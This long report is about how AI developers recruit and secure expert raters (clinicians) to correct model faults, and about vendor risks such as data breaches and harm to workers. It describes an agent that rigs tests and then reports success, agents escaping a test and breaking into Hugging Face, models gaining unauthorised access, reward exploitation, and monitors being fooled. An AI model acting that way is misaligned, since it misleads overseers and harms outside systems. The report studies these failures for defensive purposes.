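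None of these judges was a specialist working in their own field, and a psychiatrist may be harder to sway about a suicidal user than a layperson is about mirror life. A developer could still borrow the safer parts of the designs. Each clinician would record a judgement first, then read one critique attacking the reply and one defending it, each of which must quote the sentence it relies on. Some of the attacks should target replies that the senior psychiatrists consider good. If clinicians often change a correct judgement after reading those, the critiques are doing harm and the developer should withdraw them. If reading both critiques adds three minutes to a 20-minute comparison, paid time rises by 15%.

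### What one answer can show

An emergency physician who reads a chatbot's advice to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller knows at once that it is wrong. The response alone shows the error, and the physician has the medical knowledge to recognize it. Many safety faults are like this, and outside experts are well suited to judging them.

Other clinical failures aren't visible in a transcript. Psychiatrist A told Jafari and colleagues that reassuring someone they are "doing fine" might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Asking more psychiatrists to read the same sentence won't show whether the delay happened. That requires tracking what users do over the next months, with their consent.

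Some faults show up only when someone compares conversations. Suppose a chatbot tells a husband that his wife is being unreasonable, and tells the wife the same about him. It is siding with whichever spouse is using it. Each reply may seem fair given that spouse's account, so a rater who sees only one conversation has no reason to object. To find the fault, the developer has to submit the same dispute from both sides and compare the replies.

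Deception by an AI agent is even harder for experts to detect. For example, an agent might spend 300 steps repairing a company's accounting software. At step 40 it opens a file containing the answers the automatic tests expect. At step 210 it changes the program to print those answers, and at the end it reports that all the tests pass. An accountant who reads only the report would think the job was done well. Even someone who reads the whole log may have forgotten step 40 by step 210, because opening a file is ordinary.

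Reading a 300-step log at 30 seconds a step takes two and a half hours. If the agent cheats in one run out of 200, finding each case would take about 500 hours of reading and cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. The 170 clinicians could supply that many hours in a week. But dividing a log among several readers makes cheating harder to find, because each would see only part of the log and the cheating lies in the connection between two steps.

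Other evidence is more useful here. Software outside the agent's control can record every action, and the developer can compare that record with what the agent reported. Engineers can rerun the finished program against tests the agent never saw. They can also repeat the task many times, with and without signs that someone is watching, to see whether the agent behaves differently.

Examining a model's internal activity has been less dependable so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether the model is misbehaving. Such a probe could almost perfectly identify a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that RLHF had made misleading.

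The table sorts some failures by what an outside expert could conclude from a single answer or conversation. These are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Can an outside expert judge it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous dose, or a missed emergency | Usually, from one answer | None beyond current medical guidance |
| Agreement with a hopeless user late in a conversation | Usually, with the whole conversation | A decision in the policy on the disputed cases |
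| A helpline that doesn't exist | Only by checking | A search of the service's own site |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Often, for a vetted specialist | A controlled test if specialists disagree about whether it would work |
| Code that passes simple tests but is wrong | Sometimes | Tests the model hasn't seen |
| Siding with whoever is typing | No | The same dispute submitted from both sides |
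| Reassurance that delays treatment | No | What users did in the following months |
| An agent that hides what it did | Rarely, from its final report | Action logs, and reruns in a clean copy |
| A model that behaves well only when watched | No | Comparison of runs with and without signs of a test |

Outside experts can still help with cases they can't detect on their own. An accountant can explain which changes to a ledger would count as hiding a loss, and a security specialist can define when an agent has exceeded the access it was given. Engineers can then use classifiers to help search thousands of logs for those actions and give the experts the 20 or 30 suspicious runs to read in full.

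## Keeping the supply of experts reliable and safe

A developer may have vetted 170 clinicians and taught them its behaviour policy, but most of them are probably contractors who work through a vendor. The vendor also serves the developer's rivals, and it can change owners, have its data stolen or go out of business.

### Rivals with the same vendors

Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and younger labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. Surge's customers overlap with Mercor's and include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. Contractors can register with several vendors, so a developer that signs with two may be paying for access to many of the same psychiatrists.

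The overlap matters most when several developers need the same people in the same month. A newspaper story about chatbots agreeing with suicidal users could cause this, since most chatbots probably share the fault to some degree. Suppose 200 psychiatrists each give five hours a week. The order for 10,000 comparisons takes 8,000 hours, so a developer with all 200 to itself would finish in eight weeks. Three developers that placed the same order and split the hours equally would all finish after 24 weeks. If the psychiatrists served them one after another, they would finish after 8, 16 and 24 weeks. No developer would wait longer than under equal sharing, but each would have to accept the risk of going last.

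Vendors also depend on labs. When a vendor relies on a handful of them, one lab's decision to spend less can shrink the pool of experts for everyone else. Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies. Because it made that forecast for investors during a fundraising round, customers should plan on the 91% instead.

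A change of ownership can disrupt the supply of experts even faster. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Google then stopped working with Scale because a direct competitor now owned almost half of a company handling their data. According to Contrary Research, the labs had to rebuild their supply under time pressure. Rival vendors picked up the business, and Mercor's annualised revenue rose from about $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October. Adarsh Hiremath, a Mercor co-founder, said it was rare for a start-up that "your biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight". Mercor had been growing by 50% a month in late 2024, so it might have grown a lot anyway.

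Some of Scale's raters may have followed the work to other vendors, but neither OpenAI nor Google has said how many raters who knew its instructions it kept. A developer that had to switch vendors in the middle of a repair would have to teach its policy to any new raters. It might also be drawn into a legal dispute. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customers before joining Mercor.

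### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 thieves reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans code for weaknesses. LiteLLM's build process automatically installed the compromised Trivy, and TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site for Python libraries. Both versions collected cloud keys, database credentials and other secrets from the machines that ran them and sent these secrets to the attackers.

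The two versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. The number in the title of SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) comes from CloudSEK, a security company, which reconstructed it and says others need to verify it.

Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. It is less certain what the hackers took. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, reports a total of about four terabytes, of which about three were recorded interviews and identity documents and the rest was source code and a user database. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, one of whom filed a class action on 1 April.

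The extortion group Lapsus$ posted samples that included Slack material and two videos of Mercor's AI talking to contractors, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Mercor said it had "moved promptly" to contain the problem and that outside investigators were looking into it. It didn't say whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

Mercor's customers worried about more than personal data, because the breach may also have exposed labelling instructions, the criteria that labs use to select data, and training strategies, according to The Next Web, which relayed reporting by Wired. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. On 22 July, 茄子 reported that Meta still hadn't resumed, more than 15 weeks after news of the pause. In the earlier calculation, 170 clinicians needed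 13.4 weeks to complete the hopeless-user order, including recruitment, so a developer that depended on Mercor alone and paused for as long could have lost that entire period. Most customers evidently stayed, since Mercor's revenue for the half-year was 70% higher than a year before.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using a master key from a file that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). The company had noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attackers used it to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, they were using stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI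 models they could reach. A developer should therefore ask its vendors what software they use and how quickly they cancel old keys and the accounts of departed contractors.

### What secrecy costs in time

Nobody has reported that the Mercor thieves took safety data, but stolen safety data could do more harm than a stolen training recipe. A file of red-team prompts may contain attacks that still work on a model about to be released, and rubrics for weapons questions contain hazardous details. The hopeless-user data contains nothing hazardous, but it may include real people's conversations about suicide.

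One common precaution is to divide the work so that no rater learns much. Mercor's managers already do part of this, since the workers in 科技迷M's feature didn't know whose model they were training. Hiding the client's name takes no extra time. Hiding the purpose can reduce accuracy somewhat, because a clinician who doesn't know that the chatbot starts agreeing with users late in a conversation may not look for it. Dividing the work also doesn't protect against a thief who copies the vendor's whole database, which contains all the pieces.

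It would be safer for the developer to keep the material on its own machines and have raters work through a browser window that blocks copying and downloads. The vendor would then hold names and payment records but no prompts. The developer would also have to answer raters' questions on its own system, because a Slack channel full of edge cases amounts to a copy of the behaviour policy. Creating accounts for 170 people might take a few days, but the developer can do it well in advance.

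For hazardous science, security checks at hiring determine how quickly a developer can add experts. A government clearance can take months, so a developer that needs specialists quickly has only those it has already cleared. Requiring them to work in a secure office further limits the pool to people who can travel, although the work may go faster. Ten virologists working two eight-hour days in one room supply 160 hours, enough for 480 comparisons at 20 minutes each. Working five evening hours a week each from home, they would need more than three weeks. Finding two days when all ten are free could easily take longer than that, so it helps to set dates in advance.

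A developer that applied the strictest rules to everything would slow down mostly harmless work. Psychiatrists can judge invented conversations at home with ordinary precautions, and real ones after someone has removed names and places. Only a small part of a safety project, mainly work involving successful attacks and the details of weapons, needs cleared people and a locked room.

### Harm to raters, and the end of Sama

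The best-known supplier of safety labels was Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Its workers read descriptions of violence, torture, suicide and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which needed labelled examples to stop its models from producing such text. *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI*, Tabletowo's Polish article retelling a 2023 TIME investigation, says they earned at most $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read and classify 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was about half that. OpenAI said it hadn't known about the working conditions and had left them, along with the targets, to Sama.

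Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta, which isn't AI training but exposes people to similar material. Former moderators described watching hours of videos of murder and child abuse without enough access to counsellors, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Nearly 200 of them are seeking $1.6 billion from Sama and Meta. Of the workers, 140 reported post-traumatic stress, depression or anxiety, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article that draws on the Guardian. Another 30 have since sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

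Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and to provide trained practitioners on site. The Kenyan courts haven't decided who is right, but News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* reports that the Court of Appeal has ruled that the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya.

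Sama stopped moderating content but kept labelling data for Meta. Early in 2026, journalists reported that Sama's workers were viewing footage from Meta's smart glasses that included bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography. Kenya's data protection office confirmed an investigation on 31 March, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026). Meta said users consent to human review, and that it ended the contract because Sama didn't meet Meta's standards.

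Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work but failed. Sama issued 1,108 redundancy notices in April. The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for the workers, says they had six days' warning.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama was closing down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since Sama had also lost what it called a major engagement seven months earlier. Any other customer of Sama's lost a supplier through a dispute it had no part in. More than 100 former workers are still pursuing claims against Sama and Meta, but they may find little left to collect from Sama.

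Psychiatrists are better prepared than Sama's recruits were to read what suicidal users write, and they would earn far more in the hopeless-user project. But in a clinic they can act on what a patient tells them, whereas as raters they can only grade transcripts, and some of the users may have since died. Nobody seems to have measured how well clinicians cope with weeks of this work. If a fifth of them dropped out halfway through, the developer would lose some of the people who know the policy best.

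### Contractors or employees

American lawsuits mostly concern pay and employment status. Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem and the hiring firm HireArt agreed to the $12.5 million settlement but deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes the claims as unpaid wages and expenses, whereas Bianet's account also included psychological harm. Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million of the settlement, which the judge had not finally approved by 17 November.

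Mercor faces similar claims. A suit in Texas, White v. Mercor, alleges that the company wrongly treated lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors while it set their rates, controlled their hours and monitored their screens. A class action filed in California in October 2025 makes overlapping claims against Mercor and OpenAI. Contrary Research warns that if Mercor had to employ its experts, benefits, overtime and payroll taxes could wipe out its margin. Prices would presumably rise, and some projects might stop while Mercor rewrote its contracts.

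Current contracts give raters little security, so a psychiatrist with a full practice has little reason to set aside evenings for the work. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier, Scale's platform, can cancel an account immediately and without notice "for any reason", and can withhold pay it has recorded as earned if it decides that someone broke the rules. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher whose essay Infobae summarises, found the same wording on cancellation in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale platform. When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in 2024, Scale said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors".

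Published standards are stricter, but voluntary. Fairwork, a research project coordinated from Oxford that scores platforms, has five principles covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its management principle calls for due process when a platform disciplines a worker, which seems hard to reconcile with Outlier's clause on cancelling accounts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes AI companies among its members, advises buyers of data work to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot, and give workers clear instructions and a way to ask questions. At a 2024 meeting that the two organisations held, AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed that pay should improve, but no workers were present for the discussion of representation.

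### Contract terms that protect the supply

Developers and vendors keep their contracts private, so some of the clauses below may already be in use. The table separates what public evidence supports from what is only a proposal.

| Term | What it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than one vendor | A sale, breach or closure at one of them | In use. OpenAI has bought from Scale, Mercor and Handshake |
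| Psychological support | Injury, resignations and lawsuits | Sama and Meta say raters had it, and former workers say it was inadequate |
| Notice before a project or account closes | Raters leaving for steadier work | Patchy. Scale promised three weeks in Kenya and didn't deliver it, and Outlier's terms promise none |
| Retainer, a regular payment for staying available | Rivals hiring the same people | Proposal |
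| Priority clause | Waiting behind other customers | Proposal |
| Right to contract directly with raters if the vendor closes or changes owner | Losing people who know the policy | Proposal |
| Prompt notice of any breach, and deletion of finished work | Theft of safety data | Proposal |

A second vendor helps only if its clinicians are different from the first vendor's. To check, the developer could ask each vendor for an anonymised list of its qualified clinicians, with licence numbers scrambled in the same way, and count the matches. It should also give the second vendor a little real work every month, because clinicians who have never seen the behaviour policy are of limited use in a crisis.

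Retainers are affordable at this scale. Paying 170 clinicians for two hours a month at $150 an hour costs $612,000 a year before the vendor's mark-up, about half the cost of the 10,000 comparisons. The clinicians could use those hours to practise on new versions of the instructions. But a retainer that obliges people to work whenever the developer calls looks more like employment, and control over hours is one of the complaints against Mercor in Texas. Letting clinicians decline requests without penalty reduces that risk but makes it less certain who will turn up. It may be simpler to offer the dozen senior psychiatrists part-time jobs.

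Promises of psychological support should be specific enough to check. Sama's offer of unlimited counselling may have helped workers very little if they had to meet a target every few minutes. A contract could require the vendor to provide the exposure limits and paid breaks suggested earlier, and let the developer ask raters, without their managers present, whether they can use these benefits.

A priority clause doesn't guarantee access to experts if the vendor has promised the same priority to other customers. If Mercor sold first call on its psychiatrists to both OpenAI and Anthropic, it couldn't keep both promises when the two companies needed the same people at once. A developer would do better to reserve a stated number of hours from named people within a stated number of days, with a refund if the vendor falls short, and to test the arrangement once or twice a year by requesting the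 experts without warning.

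## Calling on the pool in an emergency

The closest documented case of a developer calling on experts to correct a dangerous fault is OpenAI's work in 2025 on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On 26 August, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced a 120-day programme and said the work had already begun. It updated its default model on 3 October.

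### What 170 clinicians contributed

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts or analysed the model's replies, and others rated the safety of replies from different models or advised on the general approach. OpenAI says that before it changes a model, its staff write detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation and which replies they want, and that outside experts review these guides. It hasn't published how many replies the clinicians wrote or how long they worked.

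Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies to compare the new model with older ones. At five minutes per reply and two raters for each, that comes to about 300 hours, or less than two hours for each of the 170 experts. To measure the update, OpenAI also estimated how often replies in real traffic broke its guides and automatically graded replies to hard test conversations.

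| Subject of the conversations | Undesired replies in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that broke the guides in real traffic, compared with the GPT-5 of 15 August | Hard test conversations answered as the guides require, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 77%, then 91% |
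| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer | 50%, then 97% |

For psychosis and mania, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies, while the fall calculated from the automatic grades is 89%. Part of the gap comes from the different baselines. The automatic graders also apply the guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, so a model that had learned the guides closely could score better with the graders than with a psychiatrist. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better evidence of quality, but they don't isolate the effect of the update, because they compare the new model with GPT-4o rather than the version of GPT-5 it replaced. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

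Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from the clinicians' labels. The company revised its behaviour policy around the same time, and models may have written or graded much of the training data. It also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, none of which requires new labels.

The August and October versions are seven weeks apart, but the work took longer than that, and OpenAI drew its experts from a network that was already more than a year old. On 2 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Council to Facilitate ‘Healthy Interactions With AI’*, the network had more than 250 physicians, of whom more than 90 had already contributed to research on mental health. By 27 October, more than 170 clinicians had contributed. By these counts, OpenAI added only about ten contributors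 a week, and possibly fewer, because the later count includes psychologists.

### When going back to an old model is faster

In April 2025 OpenAI had dealt with a different fault in ChatGPT within five days and without new training data. An update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began switching back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company was still only planning changes to the training when it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

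Retraining could hardly have been as fast, but a rollback only works if the developer has an earlier model without the fault. OpenAI couldn't have fixed its models' mental-health replies by returning to GPT-4o, because the clinicians found that GPT-4o gave more undesired replies than the new model. Every version a developer has kept might agree with users who feel hopeless.

More raters probably wouldn't have prevented the April fault either. OpenAI thinks one cause was human feedback itself, in the form of a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had also told colleagues that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It has since said that it will block releases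 over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good.

### Medical judges in the pandemic

A better record of experts labelling data in a hurry comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes TREC-COVID, a project that tested search engines on the growing research literature about the virus. People with medical or biological training read the articles the engines found, and marked each as relevant, partly relevant or not relevant to a question such as whether dexamethasone helps patients.

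The Allen Institute for AI and its partners first published the collection of articles on 16 March 2020. Seven weeks later, on 4 May, the organisers released the first 8,691 judgements. They ran five rounds. Teams submitted results for the last one on 3 August, and judging those results brought the total to 69,318 judgements. Contests of this kind usually allow two to six months for submissions and another one to three for judging.

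The judges came from three groups. Seventeen staff at the US National Library of Medicine, who normally label articles by subject, each agreed to judge up to 100 a week. Ten medical students in Oregon joined because the pandemic had interrupted their hospital placements. The organisers later used money from the Allen Institute to recruit 40 graduates, mostly through their own universities and contacts, to judge up to 1,000 articles each. The graduates could judge more than half of the final total, but they joined only for the later rounds, so the first rounds relied on people who were already trained or had suddenly become free.

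A fault in a chatbot won't free up psychiatrists' time. Judging articles was also lighter work than clinical grading, since the organisers assumed that one person could judge 50 an hour. At that rate, all 69,318 judgements would have taken about 1,400 hours, enough for only about 4,200 clinical judgements at 20 minutes each. Only one person judged each article, which saved time but meant the organisers couldn't measure how often two judges would have disagreed.

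Their schedule is easier to copy. According to an earlier paper by the organisers, *TREC-COVID* (2020), the judges were ready before the search teams had submitted anything, so the organisers ran a standard search program and gave the judges its results. Later, judges kept working on the previous round while teams prepared the next. A developer could have its clinicians judge the faulty model's replies while engineers prepare the first retraining. Some early labels will be wasted, as in TREC-COVID, where articles changed or disappeared between rounds and judges had to repeat some of their work.

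### What the developers did after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during similar tests. Both companies had a dangerous fault to correct and plenty of money to spend on correcting it.

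OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents built an improvised message board inside a software store and that the first message appeared on 12 May. An internal team noticed activity on the board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after its team first saw the message board.

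One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. After finding it, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no other cases as serious.

Once they understood the problem, both companies stopped some work before trying to retrain anything. OpenAI isolated the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

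OpenAI's new training concentrates on the agents' tasks and rewards. The company is extending graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward the agent for stopping when a task is broken. It is also building simulated practice tasks, called environments, that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks agents' escape attempts before they run. It had already frozen all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April, because problems were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. During that freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments and required every corrected one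 to pass a new review. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Neither company's account mentions outside raters, though both companies brought in outside investigators, including METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The companies may have used outside raters without saying so, but Anthropic at least wasn't short of people. About 50,000 had access to its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

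Raters would have had little to grade, because the agents did the damage through long series of actions. In Anthropic's cases, a single run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Security specialists might have helped earlier by checking the tests. OpenAI's models escaped from a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. The models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. If a specialist needed four hours to establish whether a task was solvable, checking all 198 would take about 800 hours, or roughly a week's work for 170 people giving five hours each. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution.

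### The case for a surge, and the case against

Experts are most useful in an emergency when they can see the fault by reading, every earlier model has it too, and the available grading models can't be trusted to recognise it. A model's tendency to agree with users who feel hopeless may meet all three conditions. The experts also cost little compared with the harm. Collecting 1,000 comparisons takes 800 hours and costs $120,000. In small experiments, about that much data has changed a model's behaviour.

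People can also catch an automatic grader that is too generous, as OpenAI's may have been on psychosis.

A surge can still go wrong if the developer has misunderstood the fault. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Researchers reran the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Anthropic had hired specialists in August to write examples that teach a model to recognise a real system, it might have paid to fix the wrong fault.

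A developer could make the same mistake with the hopeless-user fault by assuming that the chatbot misses signs of suicide risk and collecting thousands of labels on spotting them. Those labels won't help much if the chatbot already spots the signs but agrees with the user anyway because agreement earns good ratings.

Training can also teach a model to hide a fault. In February 2026 Anthropic found that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was piling on disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In the same way, a chatbot trained in a hurry might attach a helpline number to a reply that still accepts the user's despair. Monitoring can fail too. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was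 at stake.

The strongest practical objection to using the pool is that models are faster. A model can write and grade thousands of examples overnight, and Claude agents found training methods to correct ten faults in small models within 48 hours. But Anthropic hasn't tested whether those corrections last through extensive further training on other tasks. Even so, for most faults that experts can see in the text, having a few psychiatrists write a rubric, a model apply it, and other clinicians spot-check the results is a more sensible first step than hiring a thousand raters.

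### Eight weeks with a pool and without one

Suppose users and clinicians report on day 0 that a chatbot agrees with users who feel hopeless late in long conversations. The schedule below is a worked example, and some of its assumptions are optimistic.

One developer has a standing pool of 170 clinicians who know its behaviour policy, but only 100 of them can help at once, each for five hours a week. It also has a dozen senior psychiatrists who each give ten hours. Another developer has neither, so it needs three weeks to recruit, test and contract 170 clinicians and its senior reviewers, then a week to teach them the policy. Both order 1,000 comparisons at a time and take a week to retrain and test their models. Anthropic retrained weekly in 2022, but a current model may need longer.

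| Days | Developer with a standing pool | Developer without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Staff reproduce the fault, test earlier models, change the system prompt and call the pool | The same, but staff call vendors |
| 2 to 7 | Seniors settle the policy and write gold items. The pool reads conversations that a classifier has flagged, then practises | Vendors advertise while staff draft instructions |
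| 7 to 18 | The pool judges the first 1,000 comparisons | Licence checks and paid trials |
| 18 to 25 | First retraining and tests | Hiring ends on day 21 and clinicians start learning the policy |
| 25 to 36 | The pool judges 1,000 comparisons of the new model's replies | Clinicians start judging on day 28 and finish the first 1,000 comparisons on day 35 |
| 36 to 43 | Second retraining and tests | First retraining and tests, ending on day 42 |
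| 43 to 56 | Release to a few users, then to everyone | Release to a few users, then to everyone |

The developer with a pool has a corrected model to test on day 25, and the developer without a pool has one on day 42. The pool saves 17 days, or lets the developer fit in a second round of corrections before the eight weeks end. Practice and two rounds of comparisons take about 2,100 hours of the pool's time, which costs $315,000. One round with newly hired clinicians costs about $670,000, because the developer has to pay for 340 trials and a week of training. But keeping the pool on a retainer of two hours a month costs about $612,000 in every year without an emergency.

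Keeping only the dozen senior psychiatrists would save most of that money, and the corrected model would be ready only four days later than with the whole pool. After settling the policy on day 7, they could write 500 demonstrations, at half an hour each, by day 22, and the model would be ready on day 29. The developer would need other clinicians to test it, since the psychiatrists would be judging a model trained to write like them, but it could start recruiting those testers on day 0.

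### When to go on and when to stop

By day 2 the developer should know whether an earlier model is free of the fault. If one is, and going back to it doesn't bring other dangers, staff should restore it at once. This makes users safer and gives staff more time to check the data as they collect it. If staff can't reproduce the fault, they should ask the clinicians to look for examples before anyone orders labels.

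Finding examples of the fault is a good job for the first week. If a classifier flags 1,000 long conversations, the 100 clinicians can each read ten in under two hours, and perhaps 80 of the 1,000 conversations will show the fault.

On day 7 the developer should review the clinicians' practice comparisons. Each clinician does ten, which takes about three hours and produces 1,000 judgements in total. If pairs of clinicians agree less than about 70% of the time, the seniors need to settle the policy before the real work starts. That threshold is a judgement call, slightly below the 71 to 77% that OpenAI's clinicians reached. If agreement is far above 70%, the developer has reason to check whether the examples are too easy.

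The test after retraining needs hard cases. If the fault appears in one in 1,000 ordinary long conversations, an uncorrected model has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure. OpenAI instead chooses test conversations that are likely to produce bad replies. The developer could set aside 200 such conversations on day 2 and keep them away from everyone who writes training data. If the released model fails on 80 of them, a corrected model that fails on 20 has clearly improved and might go to a small group of users, with a classifier to detect the remaining failures. If the corrected model still fails on 70, it needs a different kind of data, such as demonstrations, and collecting another 1,000 comparisons would probably waste two weeks.

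Alongside these, the developer needs 200 conversations with users who are sad but in no danger. Clinicians who haven't seen the training data should also play users who feel hopeless in new ways, for example in another language or while asking for help with a job application. If the failures return in these conversations, the training has changed how the model behaves on the test without fixing the underlying fault.

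A limited release is the last check, but its value depends on how many users the chatbot has. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about 7,500 people in that group each week. The same release at a company with 5 million weekly users would reach about 75. That company could wait months for a rare failure to appear, so it would have to rely more on clinicians and on the hard test. In either case, the developer should keep the old model ready to restore, because some people in the trial will be in danger.

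### What to prepare beforehand

Most of the time saved in the worked schedule comes from preparations the developer finished before day 0. Contracts and retainers secure the clinicians' hours, but several other preparations take weeks, so the developer has to make them before an emergency too.

- **Authority to stop.** One person on duty at any hour must be able to withdraw a model or halt training without calling a meeting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a useful model, though it covers agents' actions and the company would need other triggers for what a chatbot tells users.
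- **A route for doubts.** Testers, raters and support staff need somewhere to report that a model seems wrong when they can't yet prove it. Somebody has to answer each report in writing. OpenAI had the right warning in April 2025 and again in May 2026, from its own people.
- **A previous model that works.** Staff should practise switching back to it, and run the hard tests on it, since an old model can have faults that nobody was looking for at the time.
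- **Tests and instructions for likely faults.** Senior clinicians can write hard conversations, gold items and draft rules for a dozen foreseeable faults in quiet months. The real fault will probably differ from all of them, but editing a draft takes less time than starting with nothing.
- **Permission to use real conversations.** Lawyers and privacy staff should settle in advance which conversations clinicians may read and how to remove names.
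- **A training process that accepts small corrections.** Engineers should be able to add 1,000 comparisons, retrain, and compare the result with a version trained without them. They also need to know what else changes in each run. Anthropic found in the spring that settings left over in old code had accidentally exposed some models' private reasoning to training.

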